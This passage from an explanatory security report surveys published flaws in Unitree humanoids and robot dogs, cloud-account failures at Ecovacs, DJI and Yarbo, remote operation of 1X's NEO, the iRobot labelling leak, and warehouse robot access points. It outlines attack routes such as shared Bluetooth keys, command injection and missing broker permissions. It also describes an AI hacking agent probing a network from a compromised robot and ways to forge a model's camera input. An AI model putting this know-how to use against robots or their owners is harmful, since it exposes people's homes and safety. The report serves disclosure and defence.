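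Using Protocol Buffers is not a complete safeguard. LeRobot's connection used gRPC, a communication system that normally relies on Protocol Buffers too, but its programs put pickled Python objects inside the messages and unpacked them on arrival. OpenTau avoids this problem only if its fields hold plain data. Protocol Buffers also don't control who can connect or read the traffic. gRPC supports TLS, but developers have to turn it on. SROS 2, even when fully configured on a ROS 2 robot, would not protect this second connection.

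## Unitree humanoids and quadrupeds: control gained over Bluetooth and local networks

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, China, makes relatively affordable four-legged and humanoid robots. Between September 2025 and August 2026, security researchers disclosed several flaws that let someone nearby run programs as root on these robots. Some attacks started over Bluetooth, and others from the robot's local network.

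### Who uses the robots and what runs on them

Laboratories, universities and some police departments use Unitree robots, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 robot dog by September 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Unitree's humanoids went on sale through Amazon in early 2026.

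Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The number of flaws found in Unitree's robots is therefore not evidence that other makers' robots are safer.

Unitree supplies its own software for walking and speech, and a buyer can add a robot foundation model. LeRobot supports the G1 humanoid, so a laboratory could use it to connect a G1 to a VLA such as π₀ or SmolVLA. It is unclear how many owners do this. Buyers of the EDU versions, which Unitree sells for research and teaching, are the most likely to. The published attacks target Unitree's own software, not a VLA or a WAM.

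### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and on the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share much of their firmware (built-in software), according to NVD.

The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but every unit used the same key, and Makris had published it in July. Anyone with the key could pass a robot's check for an authorised user. The robots also had a command injection flaw that let an attacker insert a command into the Wi-Fi settings, which the robot would then run as root. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but did not need a password, an account or physical contact with the robot.

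Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Makris and Finisterre published a simple proof of concept that restarts the robot, and other researchers later used their code to log in to a Go2. Makris warned that an attacker could also install a hidden program that steals data and blocks new firmware. The owner might then believe a later update had worked when it had not.

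*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes a more recent demonstration in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. The attack resembles UniPwn, but Jordan's robot may have had old firmware, so the demonstration is weak evidence that Unitree's fix failed.

### Unauthenticated messages in the Go2

An attacker had to be on the local network to exploit the next flaw. In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought a Go2 and found the flaw two days after the robot arrived (Laflamme, 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*). The Go2's programs exchange messages through DDS, and the affected firmware did not check who had sent them.

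The flaw, CVE-2026-27509, let any device on the network store a program on the robot and link it to a button on the handheld controller. The program ran as root when somebody pressed the button, and the link survived a restart. A guest with the Wi-Fi password could therefore set up the attack in one visit, and the owner could unknowingly trigger it days later.

The button press makes it harder to attack many robots at once. CISA judged that attackers could not automate the attack but that its technical impact was total, according to MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026).

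Unitree handled this report much better than it handled UniPwn. Its security team answered Laflamme within a day and had reproduced the attack by 10 November. Nine days later, the company opened an official channel for reporting flaws.

The original attack no longer worked on the standard Go2 with firmware 1.1.11 because Unitree had hidden the DDS topics the attack used. Laflamme then reached the same vulnerable code by altering the ready-made actions stored in Unitree's Android app. This second flaw is CVE-2026-27510.

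Unitree will probably leave CVE-2026-27509 unfixed in the EDU version, however, which Laflamme attributes to the "nature and requirements" of the product. Laboratories buy this version to run their own programs, which may need the topics that Unitree hides from other customers. The Go2s most likely to run a foundation model may therefore remain vulnerable to anyone on their network. A laboratory can reduce the risk by putting the robot on a separate network that visitors and office computers cannot join.

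### Two routes to root on the G1 EDU

On 27 August 2026, after about three months of work on the G1 humanoid, Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to its EDU version. Both give access to one of the robot's internal computers, which he calls the Locomotion PC.

The first, CVE-2026-76639, combines three weaknesses, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The robot passed messages from the network into its internal DDS system without requiring a login. It stored an encryption key where any program on the robot could read it. Its chat software also had a path traversal flaw, which let an attacker save a file outside the uploads folder. Nobody had to press a button for the attack to work. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) explains that the attacker did have to connect by Ethernet or through the robot's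 own Wi-Fi network.

The second, CVE-2026-76640, begins over Bluetooth. The robot accepted a first message from any nearby device, but the later steps required that robot's own secret key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the vulnerability as needing neither pairing nor credentials, which is true only of the first message.

Laflamme got the key from Unitree's cloud service, which gave it to anyone with a valid Unitree account without checking who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reports that the requester only had to know the robot's serial number. The key let Laflamme use the robot's Wi-Fi setup program, where he gained root access through a buffer overflow, a flaw in which too much incoming data overwrites neighbouring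 memory.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker using Bluetooth now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The change keeps out most strangers, but perhaps not a previous owner whose account is still linked or a former lab member who knows the password.

### Affected versions and fixes

| Flaw | Affected firmware | State of the fix |
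|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Go2 and B2, probably up to 1.1.8; G1 and H1, probably up to 1.4.4 | Unitree said in September 2025 that most fixes were complete |
| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9; Go2 EDU 1.1.11 | Attack blocked on the standard Go2 in 1.1.11; EDU likely to stay unfixed |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 | Patched in 1.1.13, February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Reportedly blocked in 1.5.5.0, September 2026 |
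| CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Cloud service fixed in July 2026; firmware reportedly fixed in 1.5.5.0 |

It is unclear which versions are vulnerable to UniPwn. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* lists 1.1.8 and 1.4.4 as the earliest affected versions. But Laflamme used UniPwn to log in to a Go2 running 1.1.7, so these are more likely the latest versions known to be vulnerable.

For the G1 EDU, Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) gives a narrower version range of 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The Hacker News notes that Laflamme's work does not establish whether version 1.5.1.1, which is within that range, is vulnerable.

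Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this himself. In October, the vulnerability tracker behind HOL Guard's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026) still listed no fix. Owners have good reason to install the update, but a laboratory should not rely on it alone.

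NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes another flaw, which would let someone alter a firmware update file for several Go2 models without the robot rejecting it. There is no public method for installing such a file without the owner's knowledge, so for now the threat comes mainly from a seller or repairer who handles the robot before its owner does.

### What the G1 sends out and what it exposes locally

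An attacker may not need root access to watch through a G1's camera. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) audited the humanoid, examining the data it sends to outside servers and the data on its local network.

During a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent telemetry (automatic status reports) to an outside server every five minutes without notifying its operator. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the tilt of the body, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services, and processor and memory use. The reports did not contain sound, pictures or maps.

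The robot published sound, video and laser distance measurements over the local network as unencrypted DDS messages, so another device on the same part of the network could record them by listening. A visitor who has joined that network may therefore be able to read the sensor stream without breaking into the robot.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found software for streaming the camera's video through Amazon's cloud, but they say they could not confirm that audio, video or spatial data left the site. However, the abstract of the longer report behind the audit, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among the data sent to external servers. The more cautious account fits the recorded reports better.

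One number in the audit leaves some doubt. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured about 1.03 megabits per second going to the main telemetry server. The reports that they captured would account for only a tiny part of that:

4,500 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 300 seconds = 120 bits per second

The measured rate is more than 8,000 times higher, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The measurement may have covered only a short burst or included unrelated traffic, or the robot may have sent data that the researchers did not inspect. A megabit per second is enough for compressed video, so the recorded reports don't rule out that the robot also sends video.

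Unitree disputed the wider suspicion in September 2025, saying that its robots are offline by default and send only basic data when connected, such as their serial number and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. Most owners would not expect that description to cover joint torques and body tilt, but these data reveal little about a room or the people in it.

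In their audit, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security design the most mature they have observed in a commercial robot, and their comparison table lists it as having no hard-coded secrets. Yet the same paper reports two keys that are identical across the fleet, one for Bluetooth messages and one for configuration files.

The researchers also installed an AI hacking agent on the robot to see whether a compromised G1 could attack other systems. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's cloud and tried to log in to a server anonymously, but the server refused the login. It prepared further attempts, which the researchers did not carry out. The test showed that a hijacked robot can be used to explore a network, but the agent did not break into any other system. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it develops the agent and the paper recommends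 defences based on the same technology.

### What root access means for the camera images

The G1's Locomotion PC controls its camera, speaker and motors, according to Хакер. This fits the audit, which found that a single supervising program managed the services for movement, voice and video. An attacker with root access to this computer should be able to see and change the camera images and command the robot.

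Laflamme demonstrated root access, but what an attacker could then do with it is inferred. The compromised computer normally reads the camera and moves the joints, so an attacker with root access could very probably do both. Feeding a model false images while the robot walks would take much more work, and none of the UniPwn, Go2 or G1 disclosures is known to include a test of this.

Shen and colleagues forged a Franka arm's joint readings without root access, but they thought it impractical to forge several consistent video streams live. Forging video is harder on a walking humanoid than on an arm on a bench, because the humanoid's camera moves with every step. The G1's camera also measures depth, and the robot carries a lidar, so forged video might have to match the depth and lidar data if any program compares them.

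The attacker's access to the camera images also depends on where the owner runs the foundation model. A VLA might run on a second computer, in the robot or elsewhere in the room. If the images pass through the Locomotion PC to reach that computer, an attacker with root access there can alter them. If the owner has plugged a separate camera straight into the second computer, the attacker would have to break into that machine as well.

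In both arrangements, the attacker could probably still move the robot from the Locomotion PC, because the model's actions pass through the walking controller to reach the motors. As on an unsecured ROS 2 network, an attacker who can command the robot directly would falsify images mainly to hide those commands.

### Spread from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. This is plausible because the attack requires only a Bluetooth radio and a key that all the robots shared, so an infected robot would already have both. However, IEEE Spectrum reports no test in which one robot infected another.

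Laflamme tested whether his Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU could spread between robots. A compromised G1 automatically attacked a second one in the same room. This shows that a robot can pass the attack on, but a test on only two robots gives little evidence of how quickly an infection would spread through a building, where walls weaken the signal and some robots are switched off or have newer firmware.

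Unlike UniPwn, this attack needed a different key for each robot, which the attacker had to fetch from Unitree's cloud. When Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, the demonstrated method of spreading stopped working, even for robots with old firmware. UniPwn's key was already public, so no change to a cloud service could have stopped it in the same way, and each owner had to install new firmware.

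An outbreak keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. A robot that is the only one in a house would usually infect none. An infection would spread much more easily in a laboratory with several Unitree robots, or at a trade fair where many exhibitors bring them. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* also argues that the spread of UniPwn would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots.

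No Unitree robot is known to have infected another outside a test. Radical Notion's *Unitree Vulnerabilities*, which predates the two G1 EDU flaws, lists 13 published flaws in the company's products since 2022. Attack code was public for ten of them, but none appeared in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. HOL Guard did not list the G1's Bluetooth flaw as exploited either.

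This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because few owners inspect the software on a robot's internal computers, and an intruder who only watched the camera would give them little reason to start. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to switch off their Bluetooth. Switching off Bluetooth would have stopped UniPwn, which reached the robot that way, but an isolated network alone would not have. Mayoral-Vilches adds that owners have to hack the robot themselves to secure it properly.

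## Home robots: camera access through vendors' clouds and remote operators

An attacker had to be near a Unitree robot to exploit its Bluetooth flaws. Many home robots also connect to their maker's cloud service so that owners can view the camera or start a job while they are out. The service has to check that each account can view and control only the robots it is authorized to use. If that check fails, a stranger in another country may be able to see inside someone's home. Makers also deliberately give access to some people, such as remote operators and workers who label images for training.

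### Two flaws in Ecovacs vacuums

The Chinese company Ecovacs sells robot vacuums and lawnmowers with cameras and microphones. Security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke presented flaws in these robots in *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, a talk at a German hacking conference in December 2023, and again in Las Vegas in August 2024.

A four-digit PIN protects the live video and remote steering on Ecovacs' flagship vacuum, the Deebot X2. Only the phone app checked the PIN, not the robot or Ecovacs' server, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). An intruder who had got into an owner's account could therefore skip the PIN by using different software. An intruder could also remotely switch off the sound that warns people when someone is watching.

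The other flaw let anyone with a phone take over the robot's computer by Bluetooth. TechSpot reports a range of up to 450 feet (about 140 metres). The attacker had to be within range only at the start, because the robot's Wi-Fi connection then provided access over the internet.

*We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera* (Fell, 2024) describes a test of the Bluetooth flaw on an X2 in Brisbane, with the owner's consent. Julian Fell, a journalist who says he does not know how to hack, stood in a park with a $300 phone while the robot cleaned a kitchen on the fourth floor of a concrete office building. The signal was weak, so he had to move closer to the fence. Once he connected, Giese took control from Berlin, and both men began receiving photographs of the owner on their screens.

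The robot kept cleaning and gave no warning sound, and the attack left no trace on it. Giese and Fell made it greet the owner by name, which he had not expected. Giese had needed only a couple of hours to work out how to take the photographs, send them to his server and play the recording. He could also have disabled the robot permanently.

Giese told Ecovacs in December 2023 that he had found a serious flaw, and he heard nothing until he went public. The company then told customers that they did "not need to worry excessively" and that an attack required special tools and physical access. Fell's test contradicts the claim about physical access, since he had not seen the robot beforehand. When Fell published in October 2024, Ecovacs had updated only some of its models and was promising a fix for the X2 in November.

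Ecovacs seems to have handled a later report better. In its *Security Advisory* (2025), the company thanks Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson for finding that the vacuums' base stations used an insecure Wi-Fi network, and it lists the versions that fix the problem. An attacker could use the reported flaws to send malicious updates to the devices or run code on them, according to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*.

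### The incidents of May 2024

On 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard broken-up sounds from his Ecovacs X2. The Ecovacs app showed that a stranger was using the robot's live camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but it started moving again almost at once, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. The same day, someone used an X2 to chase a dog in a Los Angeles home. Five days later, someone shouted slurs through an X2 in El Paso until its owner unplugged it. It is unclear how many other robots the attackers reached.

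The Bluetooth flaw is an unlikely cause because attackers would have had to be within about 140 metres of homes in Minnesota and Los Angeles on the same day. ABC News also considers it unlikely for this reason. In addition, Giese had not published the details of the flaw. The stranger's activity appeared in Swenson's app, which suggests that the attacker got in through the ordinary account system.

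Ecovacs told Swenson that an unauthorised person had obtained his password, probably through credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one website on many others. It said it had identified and blocked the attacker's IP address. In a statement that Deccan Herald quotes, the company said it had found no evidence that the passwords came from a breach of its own systems.

A stolen password would explain how someone logged in, but the PIN should still have blocked access to the camera and steering. The PIN flaw would explain how the attackers got that access, and Giese and Luedtke had described it publicly five months earlier. It is therefore a plausible cause, though nobody has shown that the attackers used it.

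The attacker's return after Swenson reset his password is harder to explain. Some services leave existing logins open after a reset, which would fit the company's explanation. The attacker may also have had another way in. Ecovacs later said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient. Swenson said the company never mentioned the flaw to him.

### One owner's credential and 7,000 DJI vacuums

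In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with his own robot's token, a credential that proves a user may see that robot's data. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

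The Romo uses MQTT, a messaging standard common in connected devices. As in ROS 2, programs publish messages to named topics and subscribe to topics to receive them. In MQTT, however, every message passes through a central server called a broker, which can be set up to limit the topics each user may read. DJI's broker had no such limits, according to DroneXL (2026). It checked that a user had a valid token, but not which robots the user owned, so anyone with a valid token could subscribe to messages from all the robots.

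DJI says that the Romo's connection always used TLS, but this encryption did not keep the messages from Azdoufal, who was a legitimate user of the server and received them after the server had decrypted them. DJI also says that it stores data in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, who disclosed UniPwn with Andreas Makris, pointed out that this does not stop employees elsewhere from reading the data.

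### What Azdoufal saw and controlled

The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration on 10 February, in which its reporter saw some kinds of access but not others. Headlines about a man who controlled 7,000 vacuums therefore overstate the evidence.

| Access | Robots involved | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports, including serial number, room and obstacles | About 6,700 in nine minutes | The reporter watched |
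| An accurate floor plan | One belonging to The Verge, in another country | The reporter compared it with the map on the owner's phone |
| Live video without the PIN | Azdoufal's own | The reporter watched |
| Live video before the owner had paired the robot with the app | One in France | Its owner, who used a limited version of Azdoufal's program |
| Steering, live video and sound | A test with a friend | Azdoufal's account |

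Each robot sent a status report every three seconds, and Azdoufal's laptop collected more than 100,000 messages during the demonstration. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, which brought the total to over 10,000 devices. Azdoufal needed only the serial number of The Verge's robot to tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left.

He could not steer that robot or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had already blocked those functions after hearing from him and The Verge. DJI acknowledges that unauthorised people could in theory have watched live video. It says this was extremely rare and that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers'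 data, but it has not explained those potential exceptions.

The repair took several steps, and DJI announced it too early.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | DJI finds the error in an internal review, by its own account |
| 8 February | DJI installs a first fix, but not on all its servers |
| 10 February | DJI tells The Verge that it has solved the problem. About half an hour later, Azdoufal shows thousands of robots still sending reports. DJI completes a second fix the same day |
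| 11 February | Azdoufal's program can no longer reach any robot |
| 17 February | At least one other flaw remains open |
| Late February | By now, DJI has fixed the flaw that let a user skip the PIN |

Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the error itself in January. The company says two outside researchers reported it afterwards. DJI later agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but did not specify which one, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). DroneXL reports that the company also promised a broader upgrade of the system.

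Owners could not have learned about any of this from the security certificates. Both the X2 and the Romo had certificates under ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer products. TÜV Rheinland, which tested the X2, told Fell that it had not examined the flaws Giese found because they fell within "professional hacking attacks". DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* describes a 2026 test of a newer Romo that found no critical, high-risk or medium-risk flaws. That test covered the robot and the app, but the permission error was on the servers.

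### Yarbo's yard robots

Within three months, researchers had found much the same error in robotic lawnmowers made by Yarbo, another Chinese company. The mowers communicate through MQTT, and they all had the same root password. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), Andreas Makris could hijack thousands of them around the world, which he proved by having his own mower run him over. He could also obtain owners' locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords, and spy through the cameras.

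CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory of 11 June, credits Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec with reporting two flaws in Yarbo's cloud. The phone app contained a login for the cloud's message broker that was the same for all users and robots, and anyone who took the app apart could find it. The broker also did not restrict a login to particular robots. Someone with the shared login could read status reports from the whole fleet and send commands to any robot using its serial number, which the reports contained.

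Yarbo needed to repair both flaws, because if it had only removed the shared login from the app, an attacker with one customer's stolen login could still have reached the whole fleet. The company told users to install version 3.17.4 of the app and said that a server update in May 2026 would add the missing restrictions.

CISA rated the severity of the shared login 9.8 out of 10 and that of the missing restrictions 8.1. The shared login scored higher partly because an attacker needed no account, whereas Azdoufal had used the token from a Romo he owned. CISA had no reports of attacks using either flaw. Its advisory covers status data and commands but does not mention camera images, so the evidence that the cameras were exposed comes from Makris.

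DJI's error was therefore not a one-off, and other makers have had different problems. In 2025, South Korean government agencies found that attackers could watch live video from Dreame's X50 Ultra and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal vacuum. CISA's *Dreame Technology iOS and Android Mobile Applications* describes apps that did not properly check a server's certificate. But the Korean agencies rated Samsung's and LG's vacuums highly, and a Roborock also did well. Researchers rarely name products in which they found nothing, so the known cases do not show what share of home robots has such flaws.

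### Whether anyone changed the images

| Case | Read access | Command access | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, Bluetooth test | Photographs from the camera | Playing sound and running programs on the robot | Not shown |
| Ecovacs, May 2024 | Live video | Steering and speech | Not shown |
| DJI Romo | Status reports, floor plans and live video | Steering, by Azdoufal's account | Not shown |
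| Yarbo | Status reports, and the cameras according to Makris | Movement commands | Not shown |

No one in these cases showed that they had altered the images a robot uses to navigate. An intruder in the cloud would have difficulty doing so, because the video sent to the owner's phone is a copy, and a vacuum can keep avoiding furniture using the images and distance measurements stored on board. Altering the copy would deceive the owner, perhaps by showing an empty hallway, but would probably not affect the robot's movements.

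The Bluetooth attack on Ecovacs came closest to write access. Giese could run his own programs on the robot's computer and reach the camera software from there. He and Fell only copied photographs, but such a program might be able to replace images before the navigation software received them. A malicious update of the kind described in CISA's Ecovacs advisory might be able to do the same.

### From vacuums to robots with foundation models

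None of these robots is known to run a VLA. The account failures would matter just as much on a robot that does, because the broker and the login system work the same way whichever model controls the robot. A maker that sells a household humanoid with remote viewing has to set the same permissions correctly, and one mistake could expose every robot it has sold.

Command access to such a robot could be more useful to an intruder. Whoever took over the X2 in Los Angeles had to steer it by hand and could do little more than drive around and shout. If a VLA controls the robot, an intruder who got into the owner's account might only have to type a task, such as unlocking the back door. Safety rules in the robot's software might block some requests, but an intruder could choose one that looks ordinary.

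Read access could also help someone prepare a physical attack. An attacker could use a cloud flaw that exposed live video and joint readings to remotely collect the early frames and movements needed for the partial-observation patch of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues. The attacker would still need access to the model's internals and someone to place the patch in the home.

The largest difference is in write access. If a maker runs its model in the cloud, the images that cross the internet are the model's input, not a copy for the owner. A broker that let any user publish images in another robot's name could then give one person write access to a whole fleet. The vacuum cases show that two makers left out the restriction that would prevent this, but they are no evidence that it has happened or that makers would send images through such a broker.

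### How people steer 1X's NEO from a distance

In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, for $20,000. 1X says that NEO works on its own by default. For chores the robot does not know, the owner can schedule an "Expert Mode" session, in which an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The operator therefore has read and command access without having to break into any system.

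These sessions may make up much of what the robot does early on. entropytown (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal test that described NEO as "still part human", and 1X job adverts that say operators will run robots "in customer homes" as the technology spreads. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should make remote work its main business, with operators miles away supplying the skill that the robot lacks. It says the company would then have to be open about when a person is in control.

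1X has announced several limits on operators. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners set time windows for remote control in an app, can keep the robot out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and can blur the faces of people who do not want to appear. Operators need the owner's approval before they take control, according to remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot*. The robot is not allowed to pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

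| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time windows and approval | When an operator can take control | Someone who gets into the owner's account might approve a session |
| Forbidden rooms | Where an operator can take the robot | The camera may see into a room through an open door |
| Blurring | What an operator sees of people | Letters, screens and possessions stay visible |
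| Opting out of data use | Whether 1X uses recordings to improve the robot | The operator still needs live video during a session |

The strength of these limits depends on where 1X enforces them. If the robot itself blurs faces and refuses to enter a bedroom, a dishonest operator or an intruder on the company's servers would have trouble bypassing the limits. If only the operator's software enforces them, someone might bypass them by connecting with different software, as was possible with the Ecovacs PIN. Blurring the video after it reaches the cloud would leave an unblurred copy there, at least briefly.

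The rules on recordings are less certain. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement from 1X saying that it does not sell the data or profile customers, and that they can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." remio takes this to mean that every buyer agrees to share data, which is hard to reconcile with an opt-out. Anyone considering a NEO should get the current terms in writing.

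A malicious operator could do harm by moving the robot's hands, without needing to alter the video. An outsider might want to alter the video that the operator sees, for example by making a lamp appear to be somewhere else so that the operator knocks it over. That would be a sensor attack on a person instead of a model. TLS with identity checks on both sides would make this attack much harder.

### How test images from iRobot's vacuums leaked

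Employees and contractors can also expose images after a robot has recorded them. In December 2022, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported on 15 screenshots that workers in Venezuela had posted to private social media groups. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum had recorded the images in homes in 2020. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor.

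iRobot had collected the images to teach its vacuums to recognise objects. It sent them to Scale AI, a company that pays people around the world to mark and name the objects in pictures. Some of those workers shared the screenshots with colleagues online, where they discussed how to label them. No one had to break into a robot or a server, since the workers needed to see the images to do their jobs.

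iRobot said that the robots were development models with hardware and software it never sold to customers. Their users were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements to send video, and the robots carried a bright green sticker warning that they were recording. The leak is therefore not evidence that iRobot took pictures from ordinary customers' Roombas, but it does show that people who agree to be recorded may not realize how many others will see the footage. iRobot said it would end its relationship with the company responsible for the leak.

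Robots that people have bought may also supply training images. *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI* quotes reporting by Fell that Ecovacs collects photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI models. The company said these users were "willingly participating" in a programme to improve its products. Pictures of real homes are especially valuable for a robot foundation model, so makers have a strong reason to collect them.

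A labeller normally sees images after they are recorded and cannot command the robot. A labeller who marks objects wrongly might teach a future model to make mistakes, but this would change the training data rather than the live sensor stream. Nothing suggests that this happened at iRobot.

### Household members

The person who set up a robot's account can usually watch its camera and send it commands from anywhere. In an abusive relationship, that person may be the attacker. Security measures against strangers are then of little use, because the abuser has the password, the PIN and any codes sent by phone.

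DJI says that remote viewing on the Romo requires the user's explicit consent. But only the person holding the phone can give that consent, and others in the room may not know that someone has agreed for them. A loud warning from the robot whenever its camera is in use would help these people more than another PIN, although on the X2 an intruder could switch that warning off.

Someone who lives in the home can also cover the camera, unplug the robot or move the furniture, so they would rarely have a reason to use a computed pattern.

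### Guests and neighbours

A guest with the Wi-Fi password could have controlled a Yarbo mower on firmware 2.3.9. The robot's built-in MQTT broker accepted connections without a login, so any device on the same network could read sensitive status data and send control messages directly to the robot, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026). Yarbo's cloud repairs alone would not have blocked this access.

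An attacker could exploit the Ecovacs Bluetooth flaw without an invitation, from a neighbouring home or a parked car within range. The flaw also exposed the home's Wi-Fi password, which the attacker could use to reach other devices. An owner who later changed the robot's account password would have had no reason to think of changing the Wi-Fi password too.

### Previous owners

A buyer of a second-hand robot has to trust the seller and the maker's reset function. TechCrunch reported in August 2024 that Ecovacs' servers kept a robot's access token after its owner deleted the account, which might let a seller spy on the buyer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the Yarbo firmware contained hidden remote access that owners could not switch off in the settings and that survived a factory reset and ordinary updates. A seller would have had to know how to use that access.

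Serial numbers create a similar problem because a previous owner may have the number on an old receipt or box. Before the repairs, anyone with a Yarbo robot's serial number and the shared login could send it commands. Azdoufal likewise needed only the serial number to find The Verge's Romo among thousands. A serial number should never serve as proof of ownership.

Sellers and repairers also have time alone with the robot. Many of the flaws Giese has found in robot vacuums require someone to connect to the robot by cable or take it apart. He considers these low-risk and does not report them to the makers. That makes sense for attacks by strangers, but a seller could open the casing and install a program that keeps working after the sale.

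Such a program might be able to change the camera images before the robot's model receives them, if the robot does not check its software at startup. No published case involves a seller who did this. The seller would have to leave the program in place without knowing where the robot would go next, so a hidden way to watch through the camera would be easier to build and more likely to be useful.

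## Warehouse robots: access through site networks, fleet software and maintenance

A warehouse has to trust many more people than the buyer of a second-hand home robot does, because installers, floor staff and repair technicians all need some access to its robots. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company owned by Teradyne, makes wheeled robots that carry goods through warehouses, factories and hospitals. Security researchers have found flaws at almost every point where someone could gain access to a MiR installation.

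### A typical installation

A warehouse management system tracks stock and orders. When goods need moving, it sends a request to the fleet manager, which chooses a robot and gives it a mission. The robot receives the mission over the site's Wi-Fi and finds its way with its own sensors. The firm that installs the robots, called an integrator, connects these parts and adapts them to the building.

Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR network requirements* (2019), which covers version 2 of the company's software, places the robots on the customer's Wi-Fi and requires the fleet manager to be on the same site and connected by cable. MiR's support staff can also reach a robot remotely through a link that the customer can switch on and off.

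| Part | Who normally uses it | What an intruder there could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse management system | Planners, IT staff, the software's supplier | Order transports |
| Fleet manager | Shift leaders, the integrator | See maps and missions, and send robots to places |
| Site Wi-Fi | Robots, handheld scanners, sometimes staff phones | Reach any robot service that the network exposes |
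| Robot's internal network and computer | Maintenance technicians | Read or change sensor data and command the robot |
| Vendor support link | The maker's support staff | Work on the robot's computer while the link is on |

MiR required only 1 megabit per second for each robot. That is enough for missions and status reports, but much too slow for running a large model on another computer. LeRobot's observations, for comparison, typically exceed four megabytes each:

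4 megabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 megabit per second = 32 seconds

A warehouse that wanted to run a VLA on a server would therefore need a much faster network or strong compression.

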